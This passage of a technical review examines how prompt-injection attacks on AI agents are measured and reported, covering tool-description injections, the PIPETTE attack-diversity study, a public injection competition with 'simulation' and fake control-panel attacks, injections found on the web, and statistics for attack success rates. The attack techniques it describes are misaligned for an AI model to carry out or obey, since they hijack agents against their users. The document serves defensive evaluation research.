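The researchers tried to predict which place is worse for a given model in each application from the model's results on the other three, and were right 76.9% of the time (interval 59.6% to 92.3%). But always guessing tool outputs would have been right in 31 of the 52 cases, or about 60%. Attacking the predicted place raised ASR from 37.5% to 44.0%, though the interval for this gain runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 18.2. The prediction failed when the researchers based it only on models from other providers. Running a small pilot of five matched cases at both places and then attacking the worse one did about as well as the original prediction,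 with an ASR of 44.1%.

The study's main weakness is that it used a single attack template. The template presents the attacker's goal as a step to complete before using the tool, which makes sense in a tool's description but less sense in the output of a tool that has already run. The same text may therefore not have been equally persuasive in both places, and a template written for outputs could have changed the rankings. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with 160 runs on four models, Gemini 3 Flash was again weaker on descriptions and GPT-4.1 was again weaker on outputs. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had been much weaker on outputs in AgentDojo, was weaker on descriptions in the replication.

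The researchers also tested three of the defences that come with AgentDojo, using three models and only the banking tasks:

| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request made attacks less successful when the text was in tool outputs but not when it was in tool descriptions, where the small rise could be chance. The tool filter, which withholds tools and their descriptions from the model, stopped every attack in both places, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many of its users' tasks. Stopping every attack was also easier than it looks, because both versions of the attack depend on the same attacker-controlled tool, and withholding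 that tool removes both. The result doesn't show what would happen if the attack text came through a tool that the task needs, as it does in the bill example.

Tool descriptions are a second entry point, and they can matter even more for a structural gate. CaMeL keeps tool outputs away from its planner, but the planner has to read the tool descriptions to write its program, so anyone who can write a description can put instructions directly into the planner's input. This would not break CaMeL's guarantee, which assumes that the tools are trustworthy, but operators who install tools from strangers need to know that this assumption fails.

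### Counting techniques instead of attacks

Many developers harden a model by adversarial training. They run an automated attacker against it, collect the injections that work, and train the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that collecting more injections doesn't always produce a stronger defence.

They compared two automated attackers that use reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection of injections and attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three methods not used in training. One was a fixed text that forges the markers between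 speakers, and the other two were searches that made around 250 attempts per pair.

Taking the most successful of the three methods, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection fell to attacks on 19 of the 40 pairs, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's fell on 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. The table gives the number of pairs hijacked out of 40, and its last column is for the researchers' own attacker:

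| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but two of those differences are only one or two pairs. Even 19 against 11 is not conclusive, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten if the two defences were equally good and the samples independent. The 40 pairs were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers picked pairs on which simple attacks had succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection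 doesn't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues think the automated attackers repeat themselves. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for reusing it as for finding a new one. Both attackers include a measure to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants might learn to resist one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

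To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues have a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They convert the descriptions into vectors and find a small set of components, called a dictionary, that can be combined to reproduce them. Another model then judges how fully the dictionary explains a new injection. Its rating becomes an explainability score (ES) between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means the technique is already in the dictionary. While PIPETTE's attacker trains, it receives an additional reward for each injection:

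```
coverage reward = success × (1 − ES)
```

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker gets almost no reward for rewording a known trick or for trying a new one that fails. The researchers rebuild the dictionary periodically, so the attacker stops getting rewarded for a new trick after using it for a while.

They also used the score to check the older attackers, measuring how well each collection explained the unseen forged-marker attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's attacks also trained the strongest defence in every row of the table. Its collection was the largest as well, at 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if its attacks are varied.

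This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The collections differ in size and in how the attackers sampled them. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement, and the researchers train PIPETTE on the same score they use to compare it with its rivals. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

The study's evaluation comes close to the remedies in the first table. The researchers trained the agents on AgentDyn and tested them on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, using attack methods kept out of training. But the test domain was only partly new. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. PIPETTE's full training method also begins with some of AgentDojo's simpler published attacks, which the researchers left out of the evaluation.

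With that full method, attacks from AgentDojo's published set and the forged-marker text succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. The stronger of the two searches still succeeded on 1 of the 40 pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, 2 with Qwen3.6-27B and 4 with GPT-OSS-20B. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks for both searches, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

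Testers can apply the lesson without a dictionary by sorting their attacks by technique, reporting the number of techniques as well as the number of attacks, and giving the ASR for each technique. To hold out a class, they choose some techniques before development starts and make sure nobody trains or tunes on them. The number of techniques depends on how finely they are divided, so testers should publish the list.

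To test on an unseen domain, the tester should likewise hold back a whole application, because a random selection of cases would share tools and attacker goals with the cases used in development. Gates need this test too, since their policies may suit only familiar tools. Progent, for instance, reduced benign utility far more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo.

### Attacks from a public competition

A competition can supply attacks that no developer has seen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

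Each of the 41 scenarios put the agent partway through a task, such as sorting emails, fixing code or using a website. The participant could write in one place that an outsider might control, and the agent then had a single turn. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. The harmful actions were close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

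Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed, so they had more information than most real attackers. Even so, few attempts succeeded, from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But excluding four preliminary scenarios, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

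Dziemian and colleagues then looked for universal attacks, meaning texts that work in different scenarios and on different models with only a few words changed. They grouped successful attacks that were very similar and kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. These attacks tell the agent that it is inside a simulation and present a fake control panel, so a test set that included all of them would count one technique 63 times. One participant wrote all 63, and three of the other groups also had a single author each.

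The researchers also tested how well attacks transfer between models. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them on every model in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12% to 69% of the time. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5.

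Dziemian and colleagues plausibly suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, which other models share. The scenarios could also explain part of the pattern, because the 44 attacks can come only from scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed, and those may be the easiest to attack on any model. Comparing the 44 attacks with attacks on other models in the same scenarios would separate the two effects. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

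A tester who borrows attacks should find out which model they originally succeeded against. Attacks collected on a weak model may fail against a strong one whether or not it has a defence, producing the same floor effect as an outdated benchmark. Attacks that succeed against a strong model are scarce but make a much harder test.

The organisers kept most of the attack texts private. They published the scenarios and the software, and offer to run the full set for others on request. The 95 attacks they published all succeeded against Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model the organisers tested. Anyone who runs those 95 on the same closed models should expect an ASR near zero, with or without a defence.

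Sealed attacks also become a weaker test as they are reused. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. The developer can train on them, so its later score on the same attacks is no longer a sealed test. Developers who see only a score, revise the defence and try again also tune it to the hidden set, but more slowly. Keeping part of the set for a single final run is sensible. Sealed attacks are also static, so they can't replace an adaptive search.

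The competition tested models without an added architecture. A tester could add a gate to the published scenarios, but a design like CaMeL would be harder to test on them because it has to plan from the user's request and can't easily take over a conversation halfway through.

### Injections on the open web

Test attacks should also reflect what agents meet in use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises searches of the public web that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in 2026. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Some of the injections it found were pranks or harmless guidance, such as telling an AI to write like a bird or to remind readers to check the facts. Others were malicious, and Google counted 32% more of these in February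 2026 than in November 2025. Without the underlying counts, this increase doesn't show how common malicious injections are.

The table compares the types that the two companies found with the nearest equivalent in testing:

| Found on the web | Nearest equivalent in a test |
|---|---|
| Text that promotes a website or manipulates search results | A false recommendation in the agent's reply, which most benchmarks don't score |
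| Text meant to stop agents from reading a page | A loss of utility under attack |
| Requests for private data such as passwords for software services | InjecAgent's data-theft cases |
| Requests to delete the user's files | An action the task doesn't need |
| Complete instructions for a PayPal payment | Attack A, the additional transfer |

Most of these are structural attacks, and neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Someone who plants an injection on a public page usually doesn't know which agent will read it or what that agent's user has asked for. Benchmark attackers know more, since AgentDojo's standard text addresses the model by name, and the competitors knew the exact tool call they wanted. In this respect, the tests are harder than the web seems to be now. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some of the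 people writing them share tools. It also found a widely distributed text that may be meant to reveal which agents are vulnerable. If so, some attackers are already collecting the feedback that an adaptive attack needs.

An agent that fails on injections like these isn't ready to browse the web, so an operator can use them as a minimum test. But they are a poor guide to the worst attacks an agent will face. Forcepoint's search flagged pages containing well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it would have missed attacks worded differently. Google's scan covered public pages, but an attacker targeting a particular victim would more likely send an email or share a document. A search for suspicious instructions would also miss attack B.

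## Counting successes and reporting the result

An overall attack success rate (ASR) depends on the mix of attacks in the test as well as on the defence, and nobody knows what proportions of real attacks will resemble attack A (the additional transfer) and attack B (the altered account number).

### How the mix of attacks changes the total

Suppose a tester runs 200 matched cases on a bill-paying agent, each with its own user task and attacker goal. Half are structural and half are semantic. These are the invented results:

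| Attack class | Successes without the gate | Successes with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 28 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Semantic | 14 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| All | 42 of 200 (21%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Overall ASR falls by about half. The whole improvement comes from the structural attacks, while the semantic ones succeed slightly more often than before. With the same success rates in each class but a different mix, the total changes a great deal:

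| Structural to semantic | ASR without the gate | ASR with the gate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 21.0% | 10.0% | −52% |
| 90 to 10 | 26.6% | 3.6% | −86% |
| 10 to 90 | 15.4% | 16.4% | +6% |

A vendor who tested mostly structural attacks could truthfully advertise an 86% reduction, while a critic who tested mostly semantic attacks could report that the gate makes the agent slightly less safe. Published benchmarks are much closer to the vendor's mix because they contain few attacks like B.

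Testers therefore have to report the result for each class. If a reader needs a single number, the highest ASR in any class is more useful than the average, because an attacker who learns about the gate can send only the attacks that still work. By that measure, the gate lowers ASR from 28% to 18%.

### Testing the matched cases

The matched cases break down as follows:

| Attack class | Succeeds only without the gate | Succeeds only with the gate | Succeeds in both | Fails in both |
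|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 26 | 0 | 2 | 72 |
| Semantic | 4 | 8 | 10 | 78 |
| All | 30 | 8 | 12 | 150 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 38 cases in which the gate changed the outcome. If the gate really made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 8 is then:

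```
p = 2 × P(X ≤ 8), where X is the number of heads in 38 fair tosses
  ≈ 0.0005
```

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall fall. Testing all the cases together hides the difference between structural and semantic attacks, just as the overall ASR does. The structural split is 26 to 0, which would happen by chance about once in 34 million tests. The semantic split is 4 to 8, with a p-value of 0.39. So the test gives very strong evidence that the gate stops structural attacks, and almost none about its effect on semantic ones.

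The gate may still affect semantic attacks, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in their ASR runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11. If the gate raises semantic ASR by 4 points, the tester would need roughly 590 matched semantic cases for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Few evaluations have nearly that many. Choi and colleagues, for example, added 108 data injections to AgentDojo.

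### What zero successes show

When no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which n independent cases would have only a 5% chance of all failing:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n
```

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version of AgentDojo has 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal. If these pairs were independent, zero successful attacks would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.3%.

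The cases are not independent, because the same goals recur. The original 629 cases used 27 attacker goals, and the office tasks seem to have gained eight more since then, for a total of 35. A gate that blocks a transfer to the attacker's account in one task will probably block it in the others too. In the extreme case, all cases with the same goal have the same outcome, so the test contains only 35 independent units and the bound rises to about 8%.

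The right bound is somewhere between 0.3% and 8%. Results with no successes can't narrow this range, because a tester needs some successes to estimate how strongly outcomes correlate among cases with the same goal. The undefended runs give a rough idea of that correlation. If it were 0.2, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the 949 cases would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2%. None of these bounds applies to attacks unlike those in the test.

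Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which it publishes the model's test results, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when its strongest safeguards were on and attackers had ten attempts at each scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a sign that the problem might be over, at least in Anthropic's own software. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browsing agent meets, the upper bound on the share of scenarios where an attacker succeeds within ten attempts would be 2.3%. That is a very good result, but an agent that visits thousands of hostile pages could still fail on some of them.

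For the gate itself, n is the number of forbidden actions the agent attempted. If the agent attempted only five and the gate blocked them all, the upper bound on the gate's failure rate is 45%. If the gate excludes the action by construction, reading the code gives better evidence than any of these bounds.

### Resampling by goal or task

When some attacks do succeed, the tester can allow for shared goals with clustered resampling, also called a cluster bootstrap:

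1. Group the matched cases by attacker goal.
2. Draw as many goals as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some goals come up twice and others not at all.
3. Take every case that belongs to the drawn goals, with its results for the gate off and on, and recalculate the change in ASR.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Suppose the 100 structural cases had come from five goals, each paired with 20 tasks, and that 20 of the 28 successes without the gate came from one goal and 8 from another. Treating the cases as independent gives an interval of 20% to 37% for the undefended ASR, while resampling by goal gives 0% to 68%. Five goals are too few for the resampled interval to be accurate, but its width correctly indicates that the test provides little evidence about other goals.

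Cases share user tasks and goals, so the tester can group them once by user task and once by goal, and report the wider interval. When a resample draws a case, it should include all of that case's repeated runs. The method fails when no attack succeeds, because every resample then has an ASR of zero. In that case, the tester has to use the upper bounds above.

The standard deviation between runs is not a substitute for this. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent's mean ASR under their adaptive attack was 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points over three runs. Each run had about 13 successes from the same 24 user tasks, so other tasks could change the mean by much more than 0.04 points.

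Anthropic's computer-use results for Opus 5 have a similar problem. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. With extended thinking turned off, ASR was 0.39% without safeguards and 0.43% with them. Anthropic rightly calls this difference noise, since it amounts to one successful attempt. But in each condition, all the successes came from one scenario. With one of 14 scenarios broken, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 30%, so the small percentages make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

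### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, well below the 99% expected after a hundred attempts if they were independent.

If the reason is that some scenarios are harder than others, a simple model fits all three figures. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. This predicts an ASR of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Three figures can't prove the model right, and a mixture of easy, hard and very hard scenarios might fit equally well. But the model shows that when the ASR is 63% after a hundred attempts, the remaining scenarios may be fairly safe from this attacker even if it keeps trying.

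The tester should list the scenarios in which an attack succeeded, because the right response depends on how the successes are distributed. If every scenario has the same small risk, limiting the number of attempts helps everywhere. If a minority of scenarios accounts for the successes, the operator can find out what they have in common and perhaps remove a tool from the agent in those scenarios.

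The same shortfall appears in Anthropic's newer results. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test. If attempts were independent, ten tries at that rate would break about 31% of scenarios, but only 11 of 129 (8.5%) broke.

Sources disagree about which test produced the Opus 4.5 figures. Narisetty et al. and VentureBeat attribute them to Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, working in coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark and quotes rates of up to 92% for competing models. Anthropic lists the benchmark and the adaptive tests as separate parts of the Opus 4.5 system card.

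The benchmark seems the more likely source because it better fits the comparison with competitors. In the Opus 5 card, at least, Anthropic gives benchmark results for competing models but Shade results only for its own. If the benchmark is the source, the hundred attempts were attacks drawn from an existing collection, and an attacker who learned from each failure might have done better than 63%.

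Reports that give a percentage of scenarios should also give the number of scenarios tested. VentureBeat reports attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, and 57.1% by the 200th with them. The two rates at the 200th attempt would match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If there were 14 scenarios, the safeguards' 21-point benefit amounts to three scenarios.

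### What counts as an attempt or a success

The choice of denominator can change the ASR as much as the defence does. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could try an attack, read the model's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the ASR is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The organisers reasonably use attempts, but nobody judged the attempts that participants didn't submit, so the count may miss a few successes.

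Their figures for individual models also depend on which participants attacked which models and scenarios. Participants could switch between them at any time, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. The organisers hid the models' names and found no clear link between a model's ASR and the number of people who attacked it. This makes the overall pattern more credible, but the competition still wasn't a controlled comparison.

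The rule for judging success also affects the attack success rate (ASR). Peng and colleagues tested their defence, SecOPD, on the dataset that Zverev and colleagues built to measure how well models separate instructions from data. The dataset's own check looks for a particular word in the reply. Peng and colleagues found this unreliable, so they used the word only to find candidates, then asked two language models three times each whether the attack had succeeded. They counted a success only if all six answers were yes. This keeps out false alarms, but a single mistaken "no" turns a real success into a failure. Because the models judge only replies that contain the word, the rule can only lower ASR relative to the word check.

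Their results also show how much static and adaptive scores can differ. All the models were versions of Qwen3.6-27B:

| Defence | Attack and dataset | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Six fixed attacks, instruction-separation dataset | 28.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Adaptive attack with ten attempts, same dataset | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | Adaptive attack with ten attempts, same dataset | 9.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | 5.5% |
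| SecOPD | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | 4.7% |

On AgentDojo the two defences differ by about eight cases out of 949, which is too few to show that one is better when the cases share goals. Under the adaptive attack on the other dataset, one fails ten times as often as the other. Some of the rise from 28.9% to 94.0% may come from giving the attacker ten attempts rather than from adaptation. Readers would learn very little from a report that gave only "ASR" for each of these rows.

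### How AI developers report injection results

Developers' system cards are now the main public source of injection results for the newest models. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is unusually detailed. It covers four tests, shown here with extended thinking on:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Source of the attacks | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Replayed from a competition | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% after 15 | Not reported |
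| Coding | Shade, tuned on earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Shade, tuned on the test scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use | Professional red-teamers | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguard is Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. This is plausible, but its results don't test it because they don't include the classifier alone. Anthropic also doesn't report how many legitimate actions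 auto mode blocked in the browser test, so we can't tell how much reaching zero successful attacks reduced utility.

A comparison of Anthropic's own models shows why the columns with and without safeguards have to stay apart:

| Model, with extended thinking | Benchmark, 15 attempts, no safeguards | Browser scenarios broken, no safeguards | Browser scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
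| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

With auto mode on, the four models have nearly the same results. Without it, attackers succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against two of them. Someone who builds a browsing agent on Mythos 5 without equivalent safeguards can't rely on the result of zero measured with auto mode on. The benchmark would also have been a poor guide to the browser test, since Sonnet 5 did worst on the benchmark and best on the browser test.

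The card also uses "adaptive" in several senses. For coding, Shade was optimised on the test scenarios using an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then ran it on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, this could explain part of the difference between its 7.03% and Opus 5's 0.56%. For computer use, the attacker was optimised directly on the test cases. Anthropic also describes the browser test as adaptive, but doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing auto mode block them. Earlier cards included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when Anthropic published the card.

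The benchmark replays 1,130 attacks from 28 scenarios, which the organisers selected because they transferred well between models. If the testers ran each attack once, 0.2% is about two successes, and the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may depend on one or two attacks. The gap between Opus 5's 2.0% and the 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be explained that way. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so this difference should if anything have favoured the other companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable, because contestants had attacked that model to produce the collection.

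More recent Claude cards use the same form. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The average improvement therefore doesn't apply everywhere.

*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, came close to Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness there was in operating graphical interfaces. Most of the tests left out the production safeguards.

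Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic system card to show that training against one kind of injection can make a model more vulnerable to another. Training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions of the model more likely to obey instructions planted in text that the user pasted. A score for tool results alone would have shown only the improvement.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 separates direct injection through the chat from attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher rates for the other attacks. An average of the two wouldn't help someone whose agent reads strangers' email much. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". That description gives no attack budget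 or success rate, so a reader can't tell from it how often attacks on Astra still succeed.

Damianakis and Psounis write that the automated attacker used on Google's Gemini 4 earns rewards for new manipulation techniques, not new wordings. The scores they quote for Gemini 3.8 Flash include a separate one for forged conversation turns. Reporting that score separately is good practice because the model's general score understated the risk by 24 points.

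These scores measure models, sometimes with learned filters and classifiers around them, but none measures a structural gate. So an operator who adds a gate still has to run the matched comparison on their own system.

### A one-page reporting template

The template below uses the invented test from the start of this section, with more invented details where needed. The failures row deserves as much care as the success rates, because readers can use it to judge whether the remaining attacks have a common cause.

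| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this model and policy, the gate reduces attacks that need an unrequested action. The claim does not cover false values in requested actions. |
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, agent software, gate and benchmark, with any repairs. The policy, and the name of the person or model that wrote it. |
| Attacker | Knows the gate's rules but not the user's request. Learns only whether the money arrived. Revised the texts for six rounds against the gated agent, then had one attempt per case. Both agents received the same texts. |
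| Attack classes | Structural: 28 of 100 successes without the gate, 2 of 100 with it. Semantic: 14 of 100 without, 18 of 100 with. Twelve injection techniques, listed separately. |
| Entry points | The bill file only. Tool descriptions and stored memory not tested. |
| Utility | Benign: 41 of 50 tasks without the gate, 38 of 50 with it. Under attack: 130 of 200 without, 142 of 200 with, not counting runs with side effects. |
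| Approvals requested | In 9 of 50 runs without an attack. The simulated user approved if the company name and amount matched the bill. |
| Cost | 1.4 times the tokens and 1.2 times the running time. |
| Intervals | Change in ASR: structural −26 points (95% interval −35 to −17), semantic +4 points (−3 to +11). Every case has its own task and goal, so the cases are treated as independent. |
| Failures | In both structural successes, the attacker's account was already among the user's past payees. Eight semantic attacks succeeded only with the gate; their logs are published. Three runs timed out and count as failed attacks and failed tasks. |
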